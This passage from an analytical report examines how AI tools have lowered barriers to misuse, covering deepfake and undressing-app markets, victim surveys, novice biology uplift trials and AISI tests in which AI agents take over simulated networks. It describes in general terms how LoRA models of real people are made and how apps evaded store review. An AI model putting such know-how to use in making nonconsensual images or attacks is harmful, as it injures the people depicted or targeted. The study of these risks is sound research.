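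The answer also depends on the quality that a misuser needs. By 2023, about six years after the forum opened, public code could turn one photograph into a simple video of the user's choosing, though running it still took some skill. A convincing video of a difficult scene still required an expert, whom a casual misuser would have to pay. Live swapping is a separate capability, and its barrier lifetime should be counted from the first live demonstration. Counted from the forum's opening in 2017 instead, it took fraudsters at most seven and a half years to start using live swaps, and perhaps less than six if the seller's first customers in October 2023 were already buying them.

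The longer times are relevant to fraud, but the shorter ones matter more for sexual abuse. Viewers of sexual deepfakes often know that the videos are fake and don't care, and Han and colleagues cite research that the harm to the person shown does not depend on realism. The difficulty Mehta and colleagues' students had making convincing videos therefore offers little protection against this abuse.

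### What forum and repository data miss

Most of this record comes from places that researchers can search. Deeptrace's audit largely skipped the dark web and non-English sites, even though it found signs of heavy use in China and South Korea. Han and colleagues read only public posts in English. In 15% of initial requests, the buyer asked makers to continue in private. The researchers could not tell from public prices whether custom videos had become cheaper.

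The video counts can't show a trend either, because Deeptrace's 2019 count of 14,678 covered many websites and the 2023 count of 42,986 covered only one. Some videos also disappear. Nearly 2,000 of the addresses Han and colleagues collected no longer worked, in most cases after the maker had asked for the video's removal.

Ajder and colleagues measured the popularity of face-swap code by its GitHub stars, which are bookmarks and don't show how many people got the software to run or what they made with it. Someone who uses a phone app may never visit GitHub and has no reason to join a forum for advice about graphics cards, so forum data mainly describe the people who care most about quality. These data probably make face swapping look harder than it is for a casual misuser, and they leave out most of the fakes such a person would make and send privately.

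## Image generators and undressing apps: how many people use them

A face swap requires an existing picture or video to put the face into. An image generator can make the whole picture from a written description, and since 2022 people have been able to download capable ones, such as Stable Diffusion, and run them on their own computers. If a generator's training pictures don't include the person a user wants to depict, the user can fine-tune it on photographs of that person. Many people then publish the result, so others can make pictures of the same person without repeating the training.

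### Downloadable models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, as of December 2024. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

Neither figure counts users or abusive pictures. One enthusiast may download hundreds of models, and a single model can produce any number of pictures, some of them harmless. Only 0.2% of the models were tagged "nude", although 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, and the paper suggests that some makers hid their models' purpose. The count also excludes privately shared models.

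To find out whom such models depict, the researchers labelled a second collection by hand. After excluding versions with few downloads, they had 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer family of generators, from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those versions depicted women. Most subjects of the 100 most popular models on Civitai worked in film, television or music, but at least one person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

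The 34,439 models came from only 2,804 people. One of them uploaded 975, and half uploaded one each. Civitai lets users tip the makers, but tips for all these models totaled only about $1,500, so few people can have made them for the tips.

Four-fifths of the models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less memory. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a generator's weights, and the computer has to store several extra numbers for each one, so training takes much more memory than making a picture. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. If the original weights form a grid of 4,000 by 4,000, or 16 million numbers, LoRA might train two strips of 4,000 by 16. Multiplying the strips together gives a correction for every number in the grid, but the computer adjusts only 128,000 numbers, 125 times fewer. Training can therefore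 fit on a graphics card made for home computers, and the strips make a small file that is easy to share.

According to makers and tutorials, 20 pictures, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes are enough to make a model. The researchers did not test these claims, and some of the most popular models used about 200 pictures. Civitai later banned models of real people, but users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

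### The undressing-app economy

A person who downloads one of these models still needs a suitable computer and some patience, but an undressing app requires neither. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the change to 2023, when one photograph and an internet connection became enough to target any woman. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The malicious technical ecosystem*, counted nearly 200 undressing programs that people without technical skills could use within minutes.

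Mantzarlis (2025) estimated in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the whole nudifier business was worth up to $36 million a year. Indicator reported that one of the best-known services had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, though some people will have visited more than once.

Many customers find undressing apps through ads. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 of these ads on Meta's platforms in 2025, and a later audit found at least 11,000 more in 2026. 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic* reported that one service got 90% of its traffic from Meta's platforms. A casual misuser may therefore come across a tool while looking at friends' photos, without having to search for one.

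Advertisement counts are a poor measure of growth because they depend on how hard the auditor looks. The non-profit AI Forensics found more than 84,000 advertisements from January 2026 onwards that matched the pattern of a single network, far more than Indicator found across all services. Indicator also noticed that some advertisements seemed to lead to services that never delivered the promised pictures, apparently because scammers had joined the trade.

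AI Forensics published its work on that network in November 2026. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains how the apps avoided detection. Someone who installed one directly from an app store saw an ordinary hairstyle and clothing editor. Someone who came through an advertisement on Meta could see different screens that offered to make sexual images. The researchers followed links between the apps' websites and found 444 app records. On September 11, only 27 of these apps were still on Google Play and 21 on Apple's App Store. Apple removed 19 after journalists asked about them.

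### What 5.5 billion downloads include

The largest figures come from *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published in October by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group. Investigators found 135 apps that would undress an AI-generated picture of a woman or put her face on a naked body. The market research firm AppMagic put the apps' combined total at 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. To find the apps, the investigators set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google, with parental controls on one account in each pair. They searched for 14 terms, then downloaded and tested the first 15 apps from each search. Every account could download dozens of the 135 apps.

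Those totals cover all uses of the apps worldwide. Both stores blocked the most explicit searches, so the investigators found the apps with broader terms, including "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". Someone who downloaded a photo editor to brighten a holiday picture counts towards the 5.5 billion. The download data are consistent with 55 million attempts to undress someone, if one download in 100 led to an attempt, or with 550,000, if one in 10,000 did.

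The group's earlier work shows how much the choice of search terms matters. In April 2026, for Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, it searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress". The apps it found had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Six months later, the group's totals were 11 times as high for downloads and 32 times as high for revenue. Abuse cannot have grown that fast in half a year, so most of the difference must come from including more general apps.

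The $3.9 billion is the apps' revenue, of which Apple and Google take a share, but Sherman (2026) writes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that the two companies made the full amount themselves. The figure also isn't comparable with Mantzarlis's $36 million, which is a yearly estimate for the undressing business alone.

The October investigation is better evidence about access than about use. It shows that a 13-year-old with a phone could get a working tool from an official store, with or without parental controls.

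### What people ask image editors to do

AI Forensics measured use more directly by putting its own image-editing demonstrations on Hugging Face, where anyone can try such programs in a web browser for free (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). The demonstrations looked like ordinary editors but returned an error message instead of a picture, and the researchers recorded only what users submitted.

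One week of data collection yielded 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650, or 61% of all requests) were for the program to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Children were the subjects of 6.7% of the sexual requests.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a minimum for such demonstrations, because theirs did not advertise sexual uses. The figure could also be too high, because users who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and people whom other services refuse may gather where filters are rare. Only 3% of the popular demonstrations the group audited checked the pictures they produced for sexual content. The 73% describes one kind of free tool, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the 5.5 billion app downloads.

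The targets differed sharply from those of the downloadable models. In a follow-up, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 96% of the requests for non-consensual images concerned people who were not public figures. Some of the uploaded pictures may have been AI-generated, and the Oxford count was bound to find famous people because it relied on the tag "Celebrity". But the difference also makes practical sense, because training a model of one person takes some work, which is more worthwhile if thousands of strangers will download it. With a tool that needs only one photograph and a sentence, a user can target a neighbour as easily as a celebrity.

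### What surveys have found

Researchers have asked very different questions in surveys of how many people make these images or appear in them. The broadest survey of adults is *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), which covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries in mid-2023. Much of the American evidence about young people comes from Thorn, a child-safety charity that surveys about 1,000 people aged 9 to 17 each year and ran a separate survey for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). The highest figures are in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026).

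| Who and when | Sample | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in 10 countries, mid-2023 | Over 16,000 | Someone took, made, shared or threatened to share a sexual image of them without consent | 22.6% |
| US, aged 9–17, 2023 | About 1,000 | Knowing of peers who had used AI to make nudes of others | 11% |
| US, aged 13–17, October 2024 | Over 700 | Someone had made a deepfake nude of them | 6% |
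| US, aged 13–20, October 2024 | 1,200 | Having made a deepfake nude | 2% |
| US, aged 13–17, January 2025 | 557 | Someone had made an AI nude of them without consent | 36% |
| US, aged 13–17, January 2025 | 557 | Having used an undressing tool on a picture of themselves | 55% |

The 22.6% for adults includes real photographs, such as those a former partner shared, as well as fakes. In an earlier study that Umbach and colleagues cite, only 1.2% of respondents said that someone had made a deepfake nude or sexual image of them. British figures mostly measure how many people have seen such images. Steel cites the regulator Ofcom's finding that 14% of British adolescents under 16 had come across a sexual AI image or video in the year before its 2024 report.

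The two American figures for teenage victims, 6% and 36%, come from surveys three months apart, so a real increase can't explain the gap. Steel's sample is probably the less typical of the two. The researchers showed 9,098 parents the full list of questions, and only 967 let their children take part. Of the 936 young people who then agreed, 264 gave an age outside the survey's range of 13 to 17. Steel excluded them, but with so many wrong ages, some of the remaining answers may also be careless.

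The 55% is also hard to believe because only 14.8% of young people had sent sexual messages or images in an analysis of many earlier studies that Steel cites. It would be surprising if almost four times as many had made AI nudes of themselves. Steel defined an undressing tool as software "that shows what individuals might look like without clothing", which some teenagers may have taken to include apps for trying on clothes. The 6% is more plausible, though Thorn also recruited from people who had volunteered for survey panels.

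Few people admit to making images of others. In Thorn's survey 2% did, or about 24 people, which is too few to say much about them as a group. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* reports that most of them said they had learned of the tools through app stores, search engines or social media. CSBA's *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material* reports that in another American survey, 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made AI pornography, though it doesn't have to depict a real person.

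None of these surveys shows whether abuse became more common as the tools became easier to use, partly because they measured different things. For example, knowing a classmate who made an image in 2023 can't be compared with appearing in one in 2024. The newest round, Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), surveyed 1,003 people aged 9 to 17 in November 2025. It covered deepfake nudes in that year's additional questions, not in the measures Thorn has tracked since 2019. In its summary, Thorn reports that 34% of teenagers had received sexual messages, requests for nudes or similar approaches online. The share rises to 45% when it includes those who had experienced deepfake nudes, sexual extortion or the sharing of real nudes, but the total doesn't show how much deepfakes contributed.

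### Did easier tools cause more abuse?

In 2024 an official of RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, said the number of children contacting its hotline about deepfake nudes and the sharing of real ones was "up significantly" on a year earlier (Los Angeles Times, *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers*, 2024).

More reports don't necessarily mean more victims. Only 34% of the victims in Thorn's survey had told a parent, and 31% of the adult victims in Umbach and colleagues' survey had told nobody. When so many victims stay silent, a small rise in their willingness to speak can greatly increase the number of reports. If the share of victims who call a hotline rose from 5% to 10%, calls would double without any increase in abuse.

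Awareness affects surveys in a similar way. In October 2024, only 31% of American teenagers had heard the term "deepfake nudes", according to Thorn (2025). As more teenagers learn the term, more victims will recognise what happened to them and say so. Surveys also miss victims who never find out that the images exist, which Education Week (2025) notes can happen.

Neither explanation can account for the downloads or the requests to AI Forensics, because those records don't depend on what victims know or report. They show that many people now use the tools, but not how many of them would have found another way to make such images.

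Some people who use these tools would have found a substitute without them. People made fake nudes with Photoshop long before AI image generators, and a buyer could pay a skilled maker for a face-swap video. Real photographs are another substitute. Almost one in four teenagers in Thorn's 2023 survey had been sent or shown a real nude of a classmate or peer, about twice the share of young people who knew of classmates making AI ones. If AI had only replaced manual editing, the number of hand-made fakes should have fallen as AI fakes spread, but nobody seems to have counted the hand-made ones.

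The best evidence on timing comes from the Oxford study. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of new LoRA models for Flux on the site depicted real people. A change in public awareness is unlikely to explain a jump in that particular month. However, some makers may have been remaking models of people they had already depicted with Stable Diffusion, and the uploads measure the supply of tools rather than the number of victims.

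Easier tools probably did increase abuse, especially of people who aren't famous. Most of the users who made about 650 requests in a single week probably had neither the skill to edit a convincing nude by hand nor enough interest to pay someone else to do it. In January 2026, users of the chatbot Grok undressed people in images on a large scale when they only had to type a request. The size of the increase is unknown and can't be inferred from the 5.5 billion downloads.

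## Experiments with beginners

In an experiment, researchers decide who gets a tool, so they can separate what it adds from what its users could have done without it. They can't do this with download counts or surveys. The most useful experiments with beginners cover deepfakes and laboratory biology. The main cyberattack tests don't involve beginners, because an AI model carries out the whole attack.

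### Making a deepfake in two hours

Mehta and colleagues, at New York University, gave 39 students two hours to make a fake video of Kevin, a member of the research team, saying a set sentence. The students received three hours of footage of Kevin and a six-second clip of someone else saying the sentence. They could use any tool they found. The researchers then invited the students back to repeat the task with two tools and tutorials the team had chosen, and 29 did.

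| What they made | Any tool (39 people) | Tools supplied (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video with fake voice | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| Fake voice only | 10.2% | 31.0% |
| Fake video only | 15.4% | None |
| Neither | 51.3% | 10.4% |

The success rate more than doubled with the supplied tools, from 9 of 39 people to 17 of 29. This suggests that many who failed at first could run a suitable program but hadn't found one. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone had already tried the task once. The ten people who didn't return may also have been the least able, which would have raised the second success rate. If all ten had come back and failed, 17 of 39 would have succeeded, or 44%, still almost double the original rate. To separate the effect of practice from the choice of tool, the researchers would have had to give half the students the supplied tools first.

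The students' requests for help may understate how hard it was to find a suitable tool. Only four of the 28 requests in the free-choice session were about finding a tool, while half were about getting one to work. Someone who has picked an unsuitable program will probably ask about its error messages without realising that a better program exists.

Five examiners, who knew that the videos might be fake, judged every finished video to be fake. The voice was the main weakness. The examiners agreed that the videos made with the supplied tools looked realistic with the sound off, but the voices sounded only vaguely like Kevin's and the lips were slightly out of sync. An unsuspecting viewer might have been easier to fool.

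These students were new to deepfakes, but all had taken at least an introductory course in programming or visual effects, and the researchers helped anyone who was stuck for more than ten minutes. People with less training would probably have done worse with the same tools. However, the tools have changed since the study appeared in 2023, and the seller of live face swaps described earlier now chooses the software, installs it and prepares the face for the customer. The 23.1% figure therefore reflects how hard the task was then and is a poor guide to what a beginner can do in 2026.

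### Beginners in a laboratory

Biology is harder to test because beginners need weeks in a real laboratory. Most earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work.

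The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know which group each one came from.

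Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without them) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, making no difference, or multiplying it by about 2.6. It is good evidence against a tenfold increase but not against a doubling.

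The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The models seemed to help most with growing cells. Among all participants, 53 of 77 people with models succeeded, against 42 of 76 without, a gap that could fairly easily arise by chance. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 51 of 64 and 40 of 64, a gap less likely to arise by chance (P = 0.025). This second result is weaker evidence than it looks because Hong and colleagues compared the groups on four tasks. If the models had no effect and the tasks were independent, about one such trial in ten would produce at least one result this strong. Leaving out people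 who dropped out may also have made the two groups less alike.

Other measures suggest that models helped, but only modestly. People with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

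### Which laboratory work was difficult

More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, although biologists usually learn this from a mentor and the researchers had expected it to be difficult. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Video may convey some hands-on skills better than text because a beginner can see how an experienced person holds and moves things.

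Assembling DNA went worse, partly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People who used the models placed their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A better model could correct such mistakes without its user gaining any skill at the bench.

Many participants also used the models poorly. Forty per cent never uploaded a picture, though the models could analyse photographs of an experiment. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so persuading people to ask more questions might not have helped.

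The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The laboratory was ready, the materials were in stock, and participants did the tasks separately and did not have to combine them into a complete project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, and they had only eight weeks. A determined person could spend years on the work, so the 5.2% is not an estimate of the chance that a real attempt would succeed.

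### High scores on a computer

A computer-only study from the same month gave a very different impression. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds, worked on longer problems, many of which required programming. Most did one task, either with or without models. The most involved tasks had a time limit of 13 hours.

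Language models raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues say the models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

On a test of practical virology problems, beginners with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for beginners without them and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI. Beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have outscored the beginners with more time.

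The beginners often did worse than the models would have done alone. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while people using models scored 25%. Most participants tried to check the answers, but a beginner who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may reject the good one.

On one long virology problem, people with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues think the models gave no advantage because everyone received the main research paper on the subject at the start, which left the models less to add. However, part of the instructions was also missing by mistake.

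The two studies used much the same generation of models, so better AI can't explain why the computer study found a clear benefit and the laboratory trial did not. Part of the explanation is that a person can answer many questions in the time it takes to grow one batch of cells, which makes an effect easier to detect in the computer study. Laboratory work also requires more than having the correct answer on the screen, because a person has to recognise that it is correct, carry it out and notice if something has gone wrong. A high score on the computer tasks therefore shows that a model can supply knowledge, but not that a beginner can use it in a laboratory.

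### How long the laboratory result will hold

One of the trial's co-authors notes in an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and its results appeared six months after the last session. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of individual models in between.

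The trial's result could go out of date faster for some tasks than for others. Newer models may already avoid many of the mistakes with DNA sequences, because this takes knowledge and calculation. Models may improve more slowly at helping someone handle cells, which depends on what the person sees and does. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters who knew the 2025 result what a repeat with 2026 models would find. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks, only slightly more than the 5.2% in 2025. This forecast is probably too low if wrong sequences were the main obstacle.

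Brent and McKelvey, whose paper for the research organisation RAND came up earlier, would expect a larger change. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they break tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as choosing between methods or working out why a step failed, and argue that a model can put advice on each into words. They think the models of late 2024 could already give meaningful help.

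Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned what he needed from the internet and solved unexpected problems as they arose. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than handling cells and viruses in a laboratory.

One bomber's success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Biology may also be less forgiving than chemistry. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that a trace of contamination usually matters little in chemistry, while a single stray bacterium can multiply and ruin a culture within hours. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. A reader who had worked with DNA called this a slight exaggeration and said that basic coordination is enough for most of the work.

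Active Site's trial gives each side some support. Most beginners learned to grow cells without a teacher, as Brent and McKelvey would predict. But the combined difficulties still kept about 94% of all participants from completing the three core tasks, even with a working laboratory. It is hard to say how much of that failure was due to tacit knowledge, since wrong sequences and lack of time also contributed.

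Laboratory robots could reduce the need for manual skill. In *LabApprentice* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments. The researchers still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results, so the work doesn't show what a beginner could do with the same equipment. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can now do some biological design work on a computer by themselves, which lets people use specialised software they could not have run before.

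Olvera says that experts have to adjust today's automated laboratories for each new kind of work, but that even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expect general-purpose robots eventually. A beginner could then rent a robot instead of learning the skills, and the barrier would be whether the laboratory's owner agreed to serve them.

### When an agent carries out the whole attack

When a chatbot explains a cyberattack, the user still has to carry it out, so the attack can fail at any step the user can't manage. An AI agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Its user mainly supplies a target and an instruction, so the user's skill matters much less. Tests of an agent therefore show roughly what its user could do with it, provided the user can get the model and start it in the right place.

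AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports such a test from April 2026. The agent started inside a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, and had to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was small and weakly defended, and there was no penalty for setting off security alerts.

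OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to take over the network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest large models took over the network in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

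| Model | Network | Full takeovers | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before. Until recently, an attacker would have needed years of training to work like that.

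The price has fallen a lot since April, though it is hard to measure exactly how much. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, used AISI's data to estimate that each successful takeover of The Last Ones by Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500. By the same rough calculation, a human expert would have charged $1,750 to $2,625 and been more reliable. Eight months later, the median takeover of a better-protected network cost about a twentieth of Bowley's estimate for Mythos Preview.

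The December test was easier than a real attack in three ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so a member of the public would not get the same help from them. Nobody was defending the network, and an active security team might have stopped some of the runs, since a 15-hour attack gives defenders time to notice it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The $168 figure may therefore be too low even for this network.

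Tests on real products also show limits. The security company Irregular asked GPT-6 Astra to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. The model succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the most difficult group, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded at 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones.

AISI's specialists prepared and started the runs, so these results don't show how a beginner would fare with the same agent. A beginner would have to obtain a model that doesn't refuse, choose a target, and profit from the attack without getting caught. Open-weight models, which users can run without the developer's safeguards, were about half a year behind the frontier at cyberattacks in 2026. A test in which beginners and professionals used the same agent to attack a simulated company would measure how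 much the operator's skill still matters.

Failures in cyber tests go out of date even faster than those in biology, because researchers can test a new model within days. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the Zero Energy network, but its successor succeeded.

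### Crimes by people with little training

Criminal cases show what beginners have done outside experiments. In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used several chatbots to create ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. A court convicted him that October. Nobody had reported any damage from the program.

Later cases were more harmful or had more potential for harm. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone in Britain was selling ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy and appeared unable to build its main parts without Claude. In February 2026, Amazon described a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skill who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The criminal relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and usually gave up on better-protected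 systems.

These cases show that people with little training can commit such crimes with AI, but not how often they do. Anthropic can see misuse of its own models but not of an open-weight model running on someone's home computer, and the police see only the people they catch. It is also unclear what these criminals would have done without AI. Ransomware was for sale long before chatbots existed, so the man in Japan might have bought a working program more easily than he made one. The Amazon case is better evidence of uplift, because AI let one person attack hundreds of targets, which would once have taken a skilled team.

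AI's help for beginners played little part in the largest recent theft. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking one of the company's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that only the use of this tool was new, and that the other steps needed no AI.

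## Forecasts of misuse and how they turned out

Experiments and criminal cases show what beginners could do with AI at a particular time, but anyone who relies on a barrier also has to forecast when it will fall. Researchers have made such forecasts about deepfakes since at least 2018, and later about AI and biology, and a few were specific enough to check.

### The bet on a political deepfake

In June 2018, several researchers bet cocktails on whether, by the end of the year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it (*Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal*, 2018). Rebecca Crootof, a legal researcher at Yale, bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world (Political Wire, *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections*, 2018). Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics programme at Harvard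 and MIT, bet against it.

No known video met the bet's terms, so Hwang's side appears to have won. In Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (2018), Hwang based his doubts on two points: deepfakes were expensive because they took data, computing power and expertise, and they gave propagandists little that a crude edit couldn't. The White House, for example, had recently shared a video in which sped-up footage made a reporter seem to assault an intern. He also bet that deepfakes would play no significant part in the 2020 elections, though he expected their cost to fall.

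He seems to have been right about 2020 as well, and later events suggest which of his two reasons mattered more. By 2024 a face swap cost almost nothing, yet The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy Yet* found that deepfakes still had little effect on elections. If cost had been the main obstacle, their influence should have grown as the price fell. More likely, propagandists had easier ways to mislead people. In late 2023 Michael Osborne of Oxford University criticised people for playing down the danger, but he later compared AI's effect on misinformation to adding a snowball to the ocean.

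Famous people can also deny a fake quickly. When a crude deepfake of Ukraine's president appeared in March 2022, people debunked it within minutes, according to the magazine The New Atlantis.

A real video may have done more political damage than any fake of that period. On December 31, 2018, the last day of the bet, Gabon's president appeared in a New Year's address after a long and poorly explained absence. A political rival and others called the video a deepfake, and soldiers then attempted a coup. Forensic analysis has not shown that the video was fake, and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* suggests that makeup and poor health explain his odd appearance. His absence had already caused instability, so it is unclear how much the suspicion contributed.

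A sexual deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist and human rights activist, had probably passed two million views before the researchers made their bet. It appeared in April 2018, and an article from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, says it reached more than half of India's mobile phones within 48 hours. That would be hundreds of millions of phones and is probably an exaggeration, but even a fiftieth of that number would exceed two million. The video could not have settled the bet, because Ayyub was not running for office. She received death and rape threats and stopped writing for months.

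### Undetectable fakes within a year

Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had expected perfect deepfakes in two to three years, but by September 20, 2019 he had shortened this to between six months and a year, according to USC ICT's *Half A Year to a Year Away From 'Perfectly Real' Deepfakes* (2019). In WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019), Li said that even the best possible algorithm could not tell such a fake from a real video.

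Li had changed his mind after seeing Zao, a Chinese phone app that used a single picture to put a user's face into film clips. He was right that face swapping had become easy, as the free apps of 2020 confirmed. But he was almost certainly wrong about perfection, at least for publicly available tools. Even the live-swap software that fraudsters were buying in 2026 had visible flaws.

The claim is harder to assess for the best laboratory work of 2020. A fair test would mix the best fakes with real videos and check whether the best detectors did better than guessing. Even if every detector failed, someone might build a better one the next year, so no test could fully confirm a claim about the best possible algorithm. In July 2020, Hwang judged in *Deepfakes* that detectors could largely contain crude fakes, but expected custom fakes by skilled makers to become the greater threat.

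Li did not share the fear about elections. He told WBUR that deepfakes weren't "the real threat" because people could spread disinformation without them.

### What researchers expected in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), an influential early survey of AI misuse by 26 researchers, covered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. The researchers offered their scenarios as illustrations and warned that some might never happen, so it would be unfair to score each one as a successful or failed prediction. Comparing the scenarios with later events still shows which misuses the researchers anticipated.

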